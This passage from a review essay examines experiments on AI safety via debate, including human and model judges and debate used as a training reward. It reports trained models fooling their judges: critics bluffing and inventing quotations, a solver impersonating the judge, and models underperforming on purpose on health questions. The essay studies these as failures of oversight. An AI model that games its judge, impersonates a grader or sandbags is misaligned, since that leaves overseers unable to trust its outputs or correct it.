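| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

With human experts, debate was significantly better than consultancy (p = 0.04) and took an average of 2.7 rounds instead of 4. With GPT-4, the two did not differ significantly.

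The scores are less impressive than the accuracy. Judges of human debates scored only slightly better on average than somebody who answers 50% and stops, because the scoring formula heavily penalizes confident mistakes. When judges of these debates were at least 95% sure, they were still wrong 12% of the time.

Michael and colleagues also had to change their experiment as they went along. They started collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop consultancy until June, and the participants changed over those months. They report partial checks for these changes. Several debates concerned the same story or question, so the sessions weren't fully independent, although the significance test assumes they were.

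The researchers argue that as experts become more skilled, debate becomes more accurate and consultancy less accurate. The comparison between GPT-4 and people fits this pattern, but neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from either human result. GPT-4 was also bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. When it was the consultant, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong one, and only 74% if it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time.

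### Why did this experiment succeed?

Michael and colleagues give three reasons for the different result. A debater in the longer format always has to expect another rebuttal, which discourages lying. The judge can also ask questions. Finally, the judge can't skim the story and so has to rely on the debaters, whereas in the earlier experiments skimming may have been more useful than reading the arguments.

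Bowman raised the first two reasons before the 2023 experiment. In the comments under his post, he suggested that several turns would be more forgiving, especially if the judge could influence the debate. But the experiment changed all three things at once and used different judges, so it can't show which of them mattered.

The studies also used different baselines. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments add anything to a set of relevant quotes, while the 2023 experiment tested whether two opposed experts are better than one who may be lying. A judge who has never seen the story would score about 50%, so the 2023 debates clearly conveyed something, but the quotes might have conveyed much of it, and no judge in that experiment saw only the quotes. The results therefore don't contradict each other, and the 2023 success doesn't show that the earlier failures were due to the short format.

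One reader suggested online that the 2023 paper was really a negative result in disguise. Julian Michael, its first author, disagreed and listed reasons why an experiment like this could fail to detect a benefit even if debate is a sound method:

- Each debate takes about two hours of people's time, so samples are small.
- The information gap is small, because the story takes only about 30 minutes to read, and the benefits of debate should grow with the gap.
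- Consultancy is a fairly strong baseline when a persistent judge can keep asking questions.

These reasons also apply to successes. A small sample makes a success less reliable as well as making a failure less informative. Only large observed differences reach statistical significance in small samples, and these often overestimate the true difference. The true advantage of debate in this setting may well be less than 10 points.

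A small information gap, like a model that is too weak, makes a success more impressive only if it also makes a bad method much less likely to succeed. Michael's reason also depends on debate's benefits growing with the gap, which the experiment did not test.

Consultancy is a demanding baseline in one respect, because the judge can question the expert, and Michael's point about persistent judges is fair. But it is a weak baseline if it is meant to represent ordinary chatbot use, because the expert has to lie half the time, while a chatbot is usually trying to give the right answer.

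Mistakes by the debaters raise a similar problem. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed important evidence, and Michael and colleagues expect stronger debaters to fix this. They acknowledge that some of the correct verdicts may also have been due to mistakes by the dishonest debater. They could count the honest debater's mistakes by rereading the story, but the dishonest debater's are much harder to count, because somebody would have to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

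In earlier debates about physics puzzles, Barnes and Christiano had found that a dishonest debater could make an argument so long that neither side could say which step was wrong. Michael and colleagues saw little of this. They note that their debates differed in many ways, for example by letting debaters quote evidence, and that harder questions might bring the problem back.

### Language models as debaters

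GPT-4's debates were no better than its consultancies in 2023, but a different team, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), soon reported a success with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They also used QuALITY and hid the story from the judge. With debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%. With neither the story nor a debate, they were right 60% and 48% of the time, respectively. Making the debaters more persuasive, without using the correct answers, also made the judges more accurate. This is better evidence for the effect of debating skill than the comparison between GPT-4 and people.

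The result depended on the judge. GPT-4-Turbo benefited greatly from the debates, Claude 2.1 benefited slightly, and GPT-3.5 showed no clear benefit.

Khan and colleagues had first tried debate on other datasets, with no hidden text. They wanted to see whether a debate would improve on a model's own answers, and it didn't. In an online discussion of the paper, a team member said these failures weren't "very strong evidence", because the team had tried for only a few weeks before moving to QuALITY.

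Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the same discussion to the abstract's claim that debate "consistently helps" models and people answer questions. He wanted the abstract to limit the claim to QuALITY and to cases where debaters know more than judges who are otherwise similar. He thought readers should take the paper as finding a case where debate works well, which is a weaker claim than picking an interesting task and then finding that debate works on it. The team replied that they would add caveats.

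Greenblatt didn't count the failures heavily against debate either. He thought debate without a hidden text probably didn't work yet because the models weren't good enough: a weak judge couldn't follow the arguments, and a strong one was too close to the debaters in ability to gain much.

It is reasonable to excuse the failures because the team had tried for only a few weeks. A sound method might need more work than that, so *a* was low and the failures are weak evidence. But the success is weaker evidence too, because the team tried several settings and reported its main result from the one that worked. The team also recommends QuALITY to other researchers partly because it suits debate. On many other datasets, a model told to argue for a wrong answer often admitted that the answer was wrong, perhaps because its training had rewarded honesty. Khan and colleagues point out that these admissions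 make judges look more accurate than they should. Such admissions were rare on QuALITY, so it is a fairer test in this respect, although the hidden text also makes it an easier test.

The four experiments differed in what the judge could see and in what they compared debate with:

| | What judges saw of the story | Comparison | Result of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | All of it, for 90 seconds | Quotes without arguments | No improvement |
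| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | All of it, for five minutes per judgement | Quotes without arguments | No improvement |
| Michael and colleagues | Only quotes | Consultancy | 84%, against 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Only quotes | Answering with no story or debate | 88%, against 60% (people); 76%, against 48% (models) |

No study in the table both hides the story from the judge and compares debate with quotes alone, so the quotes may account for most of the benefit in the successful experiments. Anyone who defends debate by saying the earlier judges knew too much for it to help should also accept that the later judges knew so little that almost any honest source would have helped them.

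The proponents' descriptions of the task also changed. After the first failure, Bowman called the application trivial. The 2023 paper, which he co-authored, says debate helps on "a realistic task". His earlier comment was partly about the single-turn format, so the two descriptions don't contradict each other. But both experiments took their stories and questions from the same dataset, and hiding the story from the judge is at least as artificial as a time limit. Michael and colleagues do list the artificial information gap as a limitation.

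### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in 2024. They used Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and equally strong or weaker models as judges. Some tasks, like QuALITY, hid a text from the judge. In others, such as mathematics, coding and logic, the judge saw the whole question, so the debaters' only advantage was their ability.

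Debate did better than consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned side. It also did better than direct answering, in which the judge answers the question alone, when a text was hidden from the judge. On the other tasks, the comparison with direct answering gave mixed results.

Direct answering is a more important baseline than consultancy for anyone deciding whether to use debate. A consultant who lies half the time can leave a judge worse off than no help at all, so debate could beat consultancy without being any better than the judge answering alone. Michael's experiment couldn't test whether debate does more than avoid the harm of a bad adviser, because a judge without the story can only guess.

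Kenton and colleagues also made consultancy less artificial by letting the expert argue for the answer it believed. Judges accepted wrong answers less often in the corresponding version of debate than in this consultancy. After a reader questioned some of their figures, they checked for bugs and published corrected plots. The main change was that judges in this consultancy baseline were more accurate than first reported, which made debate compare less favorably.

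Stronger debaters made the judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier studies. This supports part of Khan's main result but suggests that the effect was largest on QuALITY.

The judges in these experiments were models, not people. If that is a reason to discount the mixed results on mathematics and coding, it is equally a reason to discount the finding that debate beats consultancy on every task, because the same judges produced both.

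### People and models as judges in 2026

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of judge directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words. No text was hidden from the judge.

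Before the debate, each person chose between a true and a false statement. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also be wrong about how the United States regulated them.

After reading a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92), with p = 0.028. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The study included 507 people, but most were in other conditions, such as group discussions.

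This result is valuable for debate because it doesn't rely on a hidden text, which was the main weakness of the earlier successes. But it is less secure than it looks from the headline figures. The debate group happened to start below 50%, so its accuracy would have drifted up towards 50% even if the debates had only confused people into guessing again. Some of the gain may therefore have nothing to do with the arguments. The final accuracy of 57.6%, in a group of 92, is not clearly better than guessing. In a separate condition, people who read a debate on one question and then answered a related one scored 58.4%, which wasn't significantly above chance either.

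The researchers also used models as judges. In one version, the models started with their own beliefs. In another, the researchers instructed half of the judges to hold a true general belief and half a false one, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%.

| Judge | Own beliefs, before → after debate | Beliefs set by instructions, before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
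| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

\* Statistically significant change.

Debate didn't significantly help any of the three small open models tested. One of them, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The paper's title is too strong, since three of the five models in the table improved significantly in one version or the other. The comparison with people is also uneven. The models already knew most of the answers, so with their own beliefs they had much more room to get worse than to improve. Instructing a model to hold a false belief avoids that problem, but the model may then stick to the belief because it was told to, while a person with a false belief is simply mistaken. When Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed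 to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it.

The study comes close to a test that Khan's team had proposed in advance. The same team member who played down their failures had said it would count against debate if a GPT-5 debater couldn't help a GPT-4 judge when no text was hidden from the judge, on tasks where GPT-5 was much better. In the study, GPT-4o with its own beliefs didn't benefit from debates between copies of a much newer model. But GPT-4o already answered 86% of the questions correctly, so the gap in ability was probably too small for the study to settle the proposed test.

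Even with these problems, the results are a reason to be careful about using a model in place of a human judge. The five models in the table read debates from the same source but reacted in different directions, so a researcher who had tested only GPT-5.2 would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who had tested only Claude Sonnet 4. The same caution applies to Kenton's results, the 76% in Khan's study and, in a much simpler form, the neural network that judged the digits. Anyone who sets aside the failures with model judges because models aren't people has to set aside these successes too, and rely on the experiments with human judges.

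That argument has limits, because debate's inventors never expected people to judge every debate. Human time is limited, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict people's verdicts and letting it judge most debates. Such a model would learn from human judgements, unlike the off-the-shelf judges in these experiments, and it might react to debates more as people do. If it didn't, debate could help human judges and still fail with the trained judge its inventors planned to use.

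## Training models by debate

Irving and colleagues had proposed training debaters on the judge's verdicts, but few early experiments did so. One exception was *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), in which Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained language models to win debates about the QuALITY stories. They assigned each debater an answer to defend, so their experiment couldn't show whether such training improves a model's own answers. In two experiments from 2026, one by Wells, Velja and colleagues and one at Google DeepMind, the model chose its own answer to a maths problem. Both teams found that accuracy rose, but their results differed on whether debate keeps the judge reliable.

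### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model takes the place of the people who rate another model's answers. Debate adds a critic to this process:

1. One copy of the model, the solver, writes a solution to a problem.
2. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and argues that it is wrong.
3. A weaker model, the judge, reads both and decides whether the solver's final answer is correct.
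4. Training adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to win in each role. The judge stays frozen, meaning that its weights don't change.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's version. The judge gives eight separate verdicts on each debate. The solver's reward *r* is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight verdicts accept the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

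Training does not use the correct answers to compute the rewards. After training, developers would keep the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate.

The danger is reward hacking, which here means fooling the judge. Kenton and colleagues measure it as a falling match between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

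MCC = (A·D − B·C) / √((A + B)(A + C)(D + B)(D + C))

A is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, B the number of wrong ones it accepts, C the number of correct ones it rejects, and D the number of wrong ones it rejects. Here is an imaginary judge of 60 correct and 40 wrong solutions:

| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Solver's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
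| Before training | 50 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Solver has learned to fool the judge | 58 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Critic has learned to fool the judge | 20 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

MCC falls no matter which player fools the judge. It can also fall when the solver improves, because the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Researchers therefore need to read what the players wrote as well.

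### A critic that learned to bluff

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on the harder problems in MATH, a dataset of competition questions for school students. The judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They compared debate with training that had no critic and with training on the correct answers.

With the Llama judge, debate produced more accurate solutions than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on the correct answers. In the longer version, where the solver could reply and the critic then had the last word, the judge became much less reliable after about 50 training steps. It rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. The critic also learned to call a solution correct at first and then attack it in the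 final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

The solver kept improving even though the judge rejected most of its work, because training compares several attempts at the same problem and only requires that some do better than others. If correct solutions win 10% of the time and wrong ones 2%, the solver still does better by being correct.

Wells and colleagues were cautious about their success. The reported curves came from a single random seed, and the researchers had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the version without a critic.

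### A judge that stayed reliable

DeepMind's experiment was similar in design but used more capable models and harder problems, comparable to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained | Qwen3-30B-A3B | A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
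| Problems | Harder part of MATH | Private dataset similar to AIME |
| Limit on reasoning | 768 tokens (words or word fragments) | No such limit |
| Limit on critiques | 768 tokens | 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Longest debate | Solution, critique, reply, final critique | Solution, critique, reply |

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy rose and then fell. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

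With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The solver didn't develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic mostly pointed out skipped steps or quibbled about the problem's wording. Kenton and colleagues had instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely did, because its reward depended on getting them rejected.

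They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This made the judge easier to fool, but its verdicts were still more reliable with a critic than without one. Letting the solver reply to the critic made the verdicts more reliable still, and brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. This is encouraging for longer debates, but the critic now invented quotations, and the solver responded with accusations and capital letters.

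### What the 45% means

At their peaks, accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with training on verified answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

or 45% of the gap, which is a gain of about two percentage points. This is not quite the PGR of the weak-to-strong experiments, which starts from the weak supervisor's own score. The judge can solve 66.7% of the problems itself. Starting from there, training without a critic already recovers about 56% of the gap, and debate recovers about 76%.

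Comparing the peaks favours training without a critic, because only someone with the correct answers could know to stop at the peak. If developers trained for too long, they would lose more without a critic than with one. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the stability more important than the two points, which seems right.

The precise figure is less reliable because it combines three runs without a critic, four debate runs with different settings, and only one run on verified answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they admit this is overconfident because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

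The stability might also come partly from slower training. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver trained more slowly may take longer to learn to fool the judge. Slower training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training and did not then collapse. Training without a critic at the same lower rate would be a better comparison.

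### Was the other experiment too easy?

According to Kenton and colleagues, the two results differ because Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them, which left little to learn. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model artificially by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

This argument has some merit. If nearly every solution is correct, a critic rewarded only for rejections will seldom have a real mistake to point out, and otherwise has to invent one. An easy task also leaves little for debate to improve. When Wells and colleagues used Qwen itself as the judge, it was almost perfect before training began, and debate did no better than training without a critic. But their more favourable accuracy result came from the Llama judge, where the methods did differ.

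DeepMind's preliminary experiments are evidence against this explanation. On its harder problems, with no limit on critique length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, exploited the judge's preference for long answers and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in a blog post with the same title as the paper that accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default unless something restricts the players. The critic can therefore dominate without an easy dataset and a weakened model.

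Critique length may explain more of the difference. A limit of 768 tokens allows several hundred words, several times DeepMind's longest limit. Repeating the experiment on MATH with 150-word critiques would test this.

Wells and colleagues had given a different explanation before DeepMind's paper appeared. They blamed two rules of the debate, under which the critic gains only from rejections and speaks last, and they expected similar behaviour with other models and tasks. DeepMind's runs without a word limit support that prediction. But its successful two-turn debates had the same two rules, so the rules alone don't guarantee failure.

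The two results also look less different if only the solver's answers matter. Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that it is acceptable for the critic to lie, as long as the solver's first answer is correct and aligned. By that standard, Wells and colleagues' experiment succeeded, because accuracy rose despite the bluffing. A defender of DeepMind's interpretation could reply that a fooled judge will eventually stop rewarding correct answers, as happened in DeepMind's own runs without a word limit. That is a good reason to worry about a falling MCC and to treat the bluffing as a warning about longer training, but the rise in accuracy still counts.

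### Better realism and shared limits

DeepMind's experiment is more realistic in several ways. The solver started slightly weaker than the judge and overtook it during training, as a new model might overtake the older one that supervises it. The solver also had room to improve at both solving and criticising. The researchers also retrained all of a highly capable model's weights and didn't need to restrict its reasoning.

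Wells and colleagues' experiment is closer to the target setting in one respect, because their Llama judge came from a different family of models than the solver, while DeepMind's judge and solver have similar designs and training data. Kenton and colleagues note that this similarity is unlike the case of people supervising a superhuman system, which might make different kinds of mistakes than people do. They add that this difference may matter less if each generation of AI judges the next.

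The 150-word limit is partly a rule of the method, because developers could impose it in real training too. But if real flaws take longer to explain, the same limit would hinder critics more than it does in the experiment. A critic may be able to identify a wrong step in a competition problem in 100 words, but not a subtle error in a long research project. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may prevent useful explanations even in mathematics.

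Both experiments used maths problems whose answers researchers could check. Neither team used those answers as rewards in debate, but DeepMind's team needed them to see that the judge was failing and that shorter critiques helped. Without an answer key, developers might not notice that their rules had failed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model in place of the answer key while training smaller ones. This would help with experiments, but it assumes the powerful model is reliable.

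The gap in ability between judge and solver was also modest. DeepMind's judge could solve about two thirds of the problems, and the best solver about three quarters. It isn't clear that this gap is what makes a judge easy to fool. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained very small solvers without a critic, mostly against judges at least as large as themselves. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were harder to fool, but even a judge about 15 times larger than the solver went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to 47%. With only 12 combinations of solver and judge, Wang could not separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's quality.

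Neither experiment tested splitting a claim into smaller ones, the feature that is supposed to make debate work on very large problems. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it. Suppose the solver says two thirds of the papers do, but fewer than half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support are false examples, so a critic who picks one at random has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie. If the solver says that exactly 50 of 99 papers support the claim, the critic might have to check all 50 to find a single error that reverses the conclusion. Their rules let the critic win by pointing this out. Otherwise the debate moves to the paper the critic chose, and continues to smaller claims until a person can check the one that remains.

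In the maths experiments, the judge read the whole solution and decided whether the final answer was right, which worked because the solutions were short. The judge might also have to solve the problem itself, since a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer.

### When a critic helps without training

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested, without training any of the models, whether a critic makes a weaker judge's verdicts more accurate. The critic could agree or disagree with the solver. For three of five pairs of models, debate improved the verdicts compared with consultancy, in which the solver defends its answer without a critic.

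In the three successful pairs, the critic classified answers as right or wrong more accurately than the judge did from the solution alone. The judge also checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairs, so the study can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because they found it in the same five pairs that it explains. It does fit Wells and colleagues' result with the nearly perfect Qwen judge, which a critic could do little to improve.

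A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics. It reports macro-F1, which averages how well the judge recognises correct answers and wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything when 60% of answers are correct is right 60% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.375.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
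| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

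Elasky and colleagues count five successes out of eight because they compare debate with consultancy. A judge that sees only the solution is a more relevant baseline for training, since it would supply the rewards if there were no critic. Debate clearly beat that baseline in four cases. With gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well without any arguments.

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the setup is a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, because the critic is free to agree. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial, and said they wanted to study what happens under training. A critic that is free to agree has less incentive to bluff than one rewarded in training for every rejection, so the success of these debates doesn't show that a trained critic would stay useful.

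It is also unclear whether the critic needs to be trained. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training by generating many solutions and keeping those the judge rated highest. Jacob Pfau, one of Wells's co-authors, also worked on this study. On coding problems, selecting solutions this way lowered their accuracy, and adding a critic prevented the drop. Also selecting the most persuasive critiques made almost no further difference. DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion in preliminary runs, where debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic. Arcadia's main analysis used only 28 questions and changed no model's weights, so its result is weaker evidence about long training. DeepMind gives few details of its frozen-critic runs.

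### Models instructed to fail

A model might also try to hide a skill during training. Kenton and colleagues tested this by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. With training, the solver learned to ignore the instruction and eventually reached about the same accuracy as before. They call this a relatively mild test.

Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result using the same Qwen model and a similar debate set-up to Wells and colleagues. They first trained the model to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. During debate training, they told the debaters to keep failing on health questions, about 14% of the total. Accuracy recovered much more slowly on health than on the other subjects, and longer debates slowed the recovery on health further.

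The judges usually recognised and penalised the deliberate failures. The problem was that improvement on other subjects no longer carried over to health. When health questions made up half of the training, accuracy on health recovered as fast as accuracy on the other subjects. DeepMind's instruction applied to the whole task, so the solver never needed to transfer improvement between subjects. DeepMind's success is therefore only weak evidence that debate training would correct a model that underperforms on a few rare topics.
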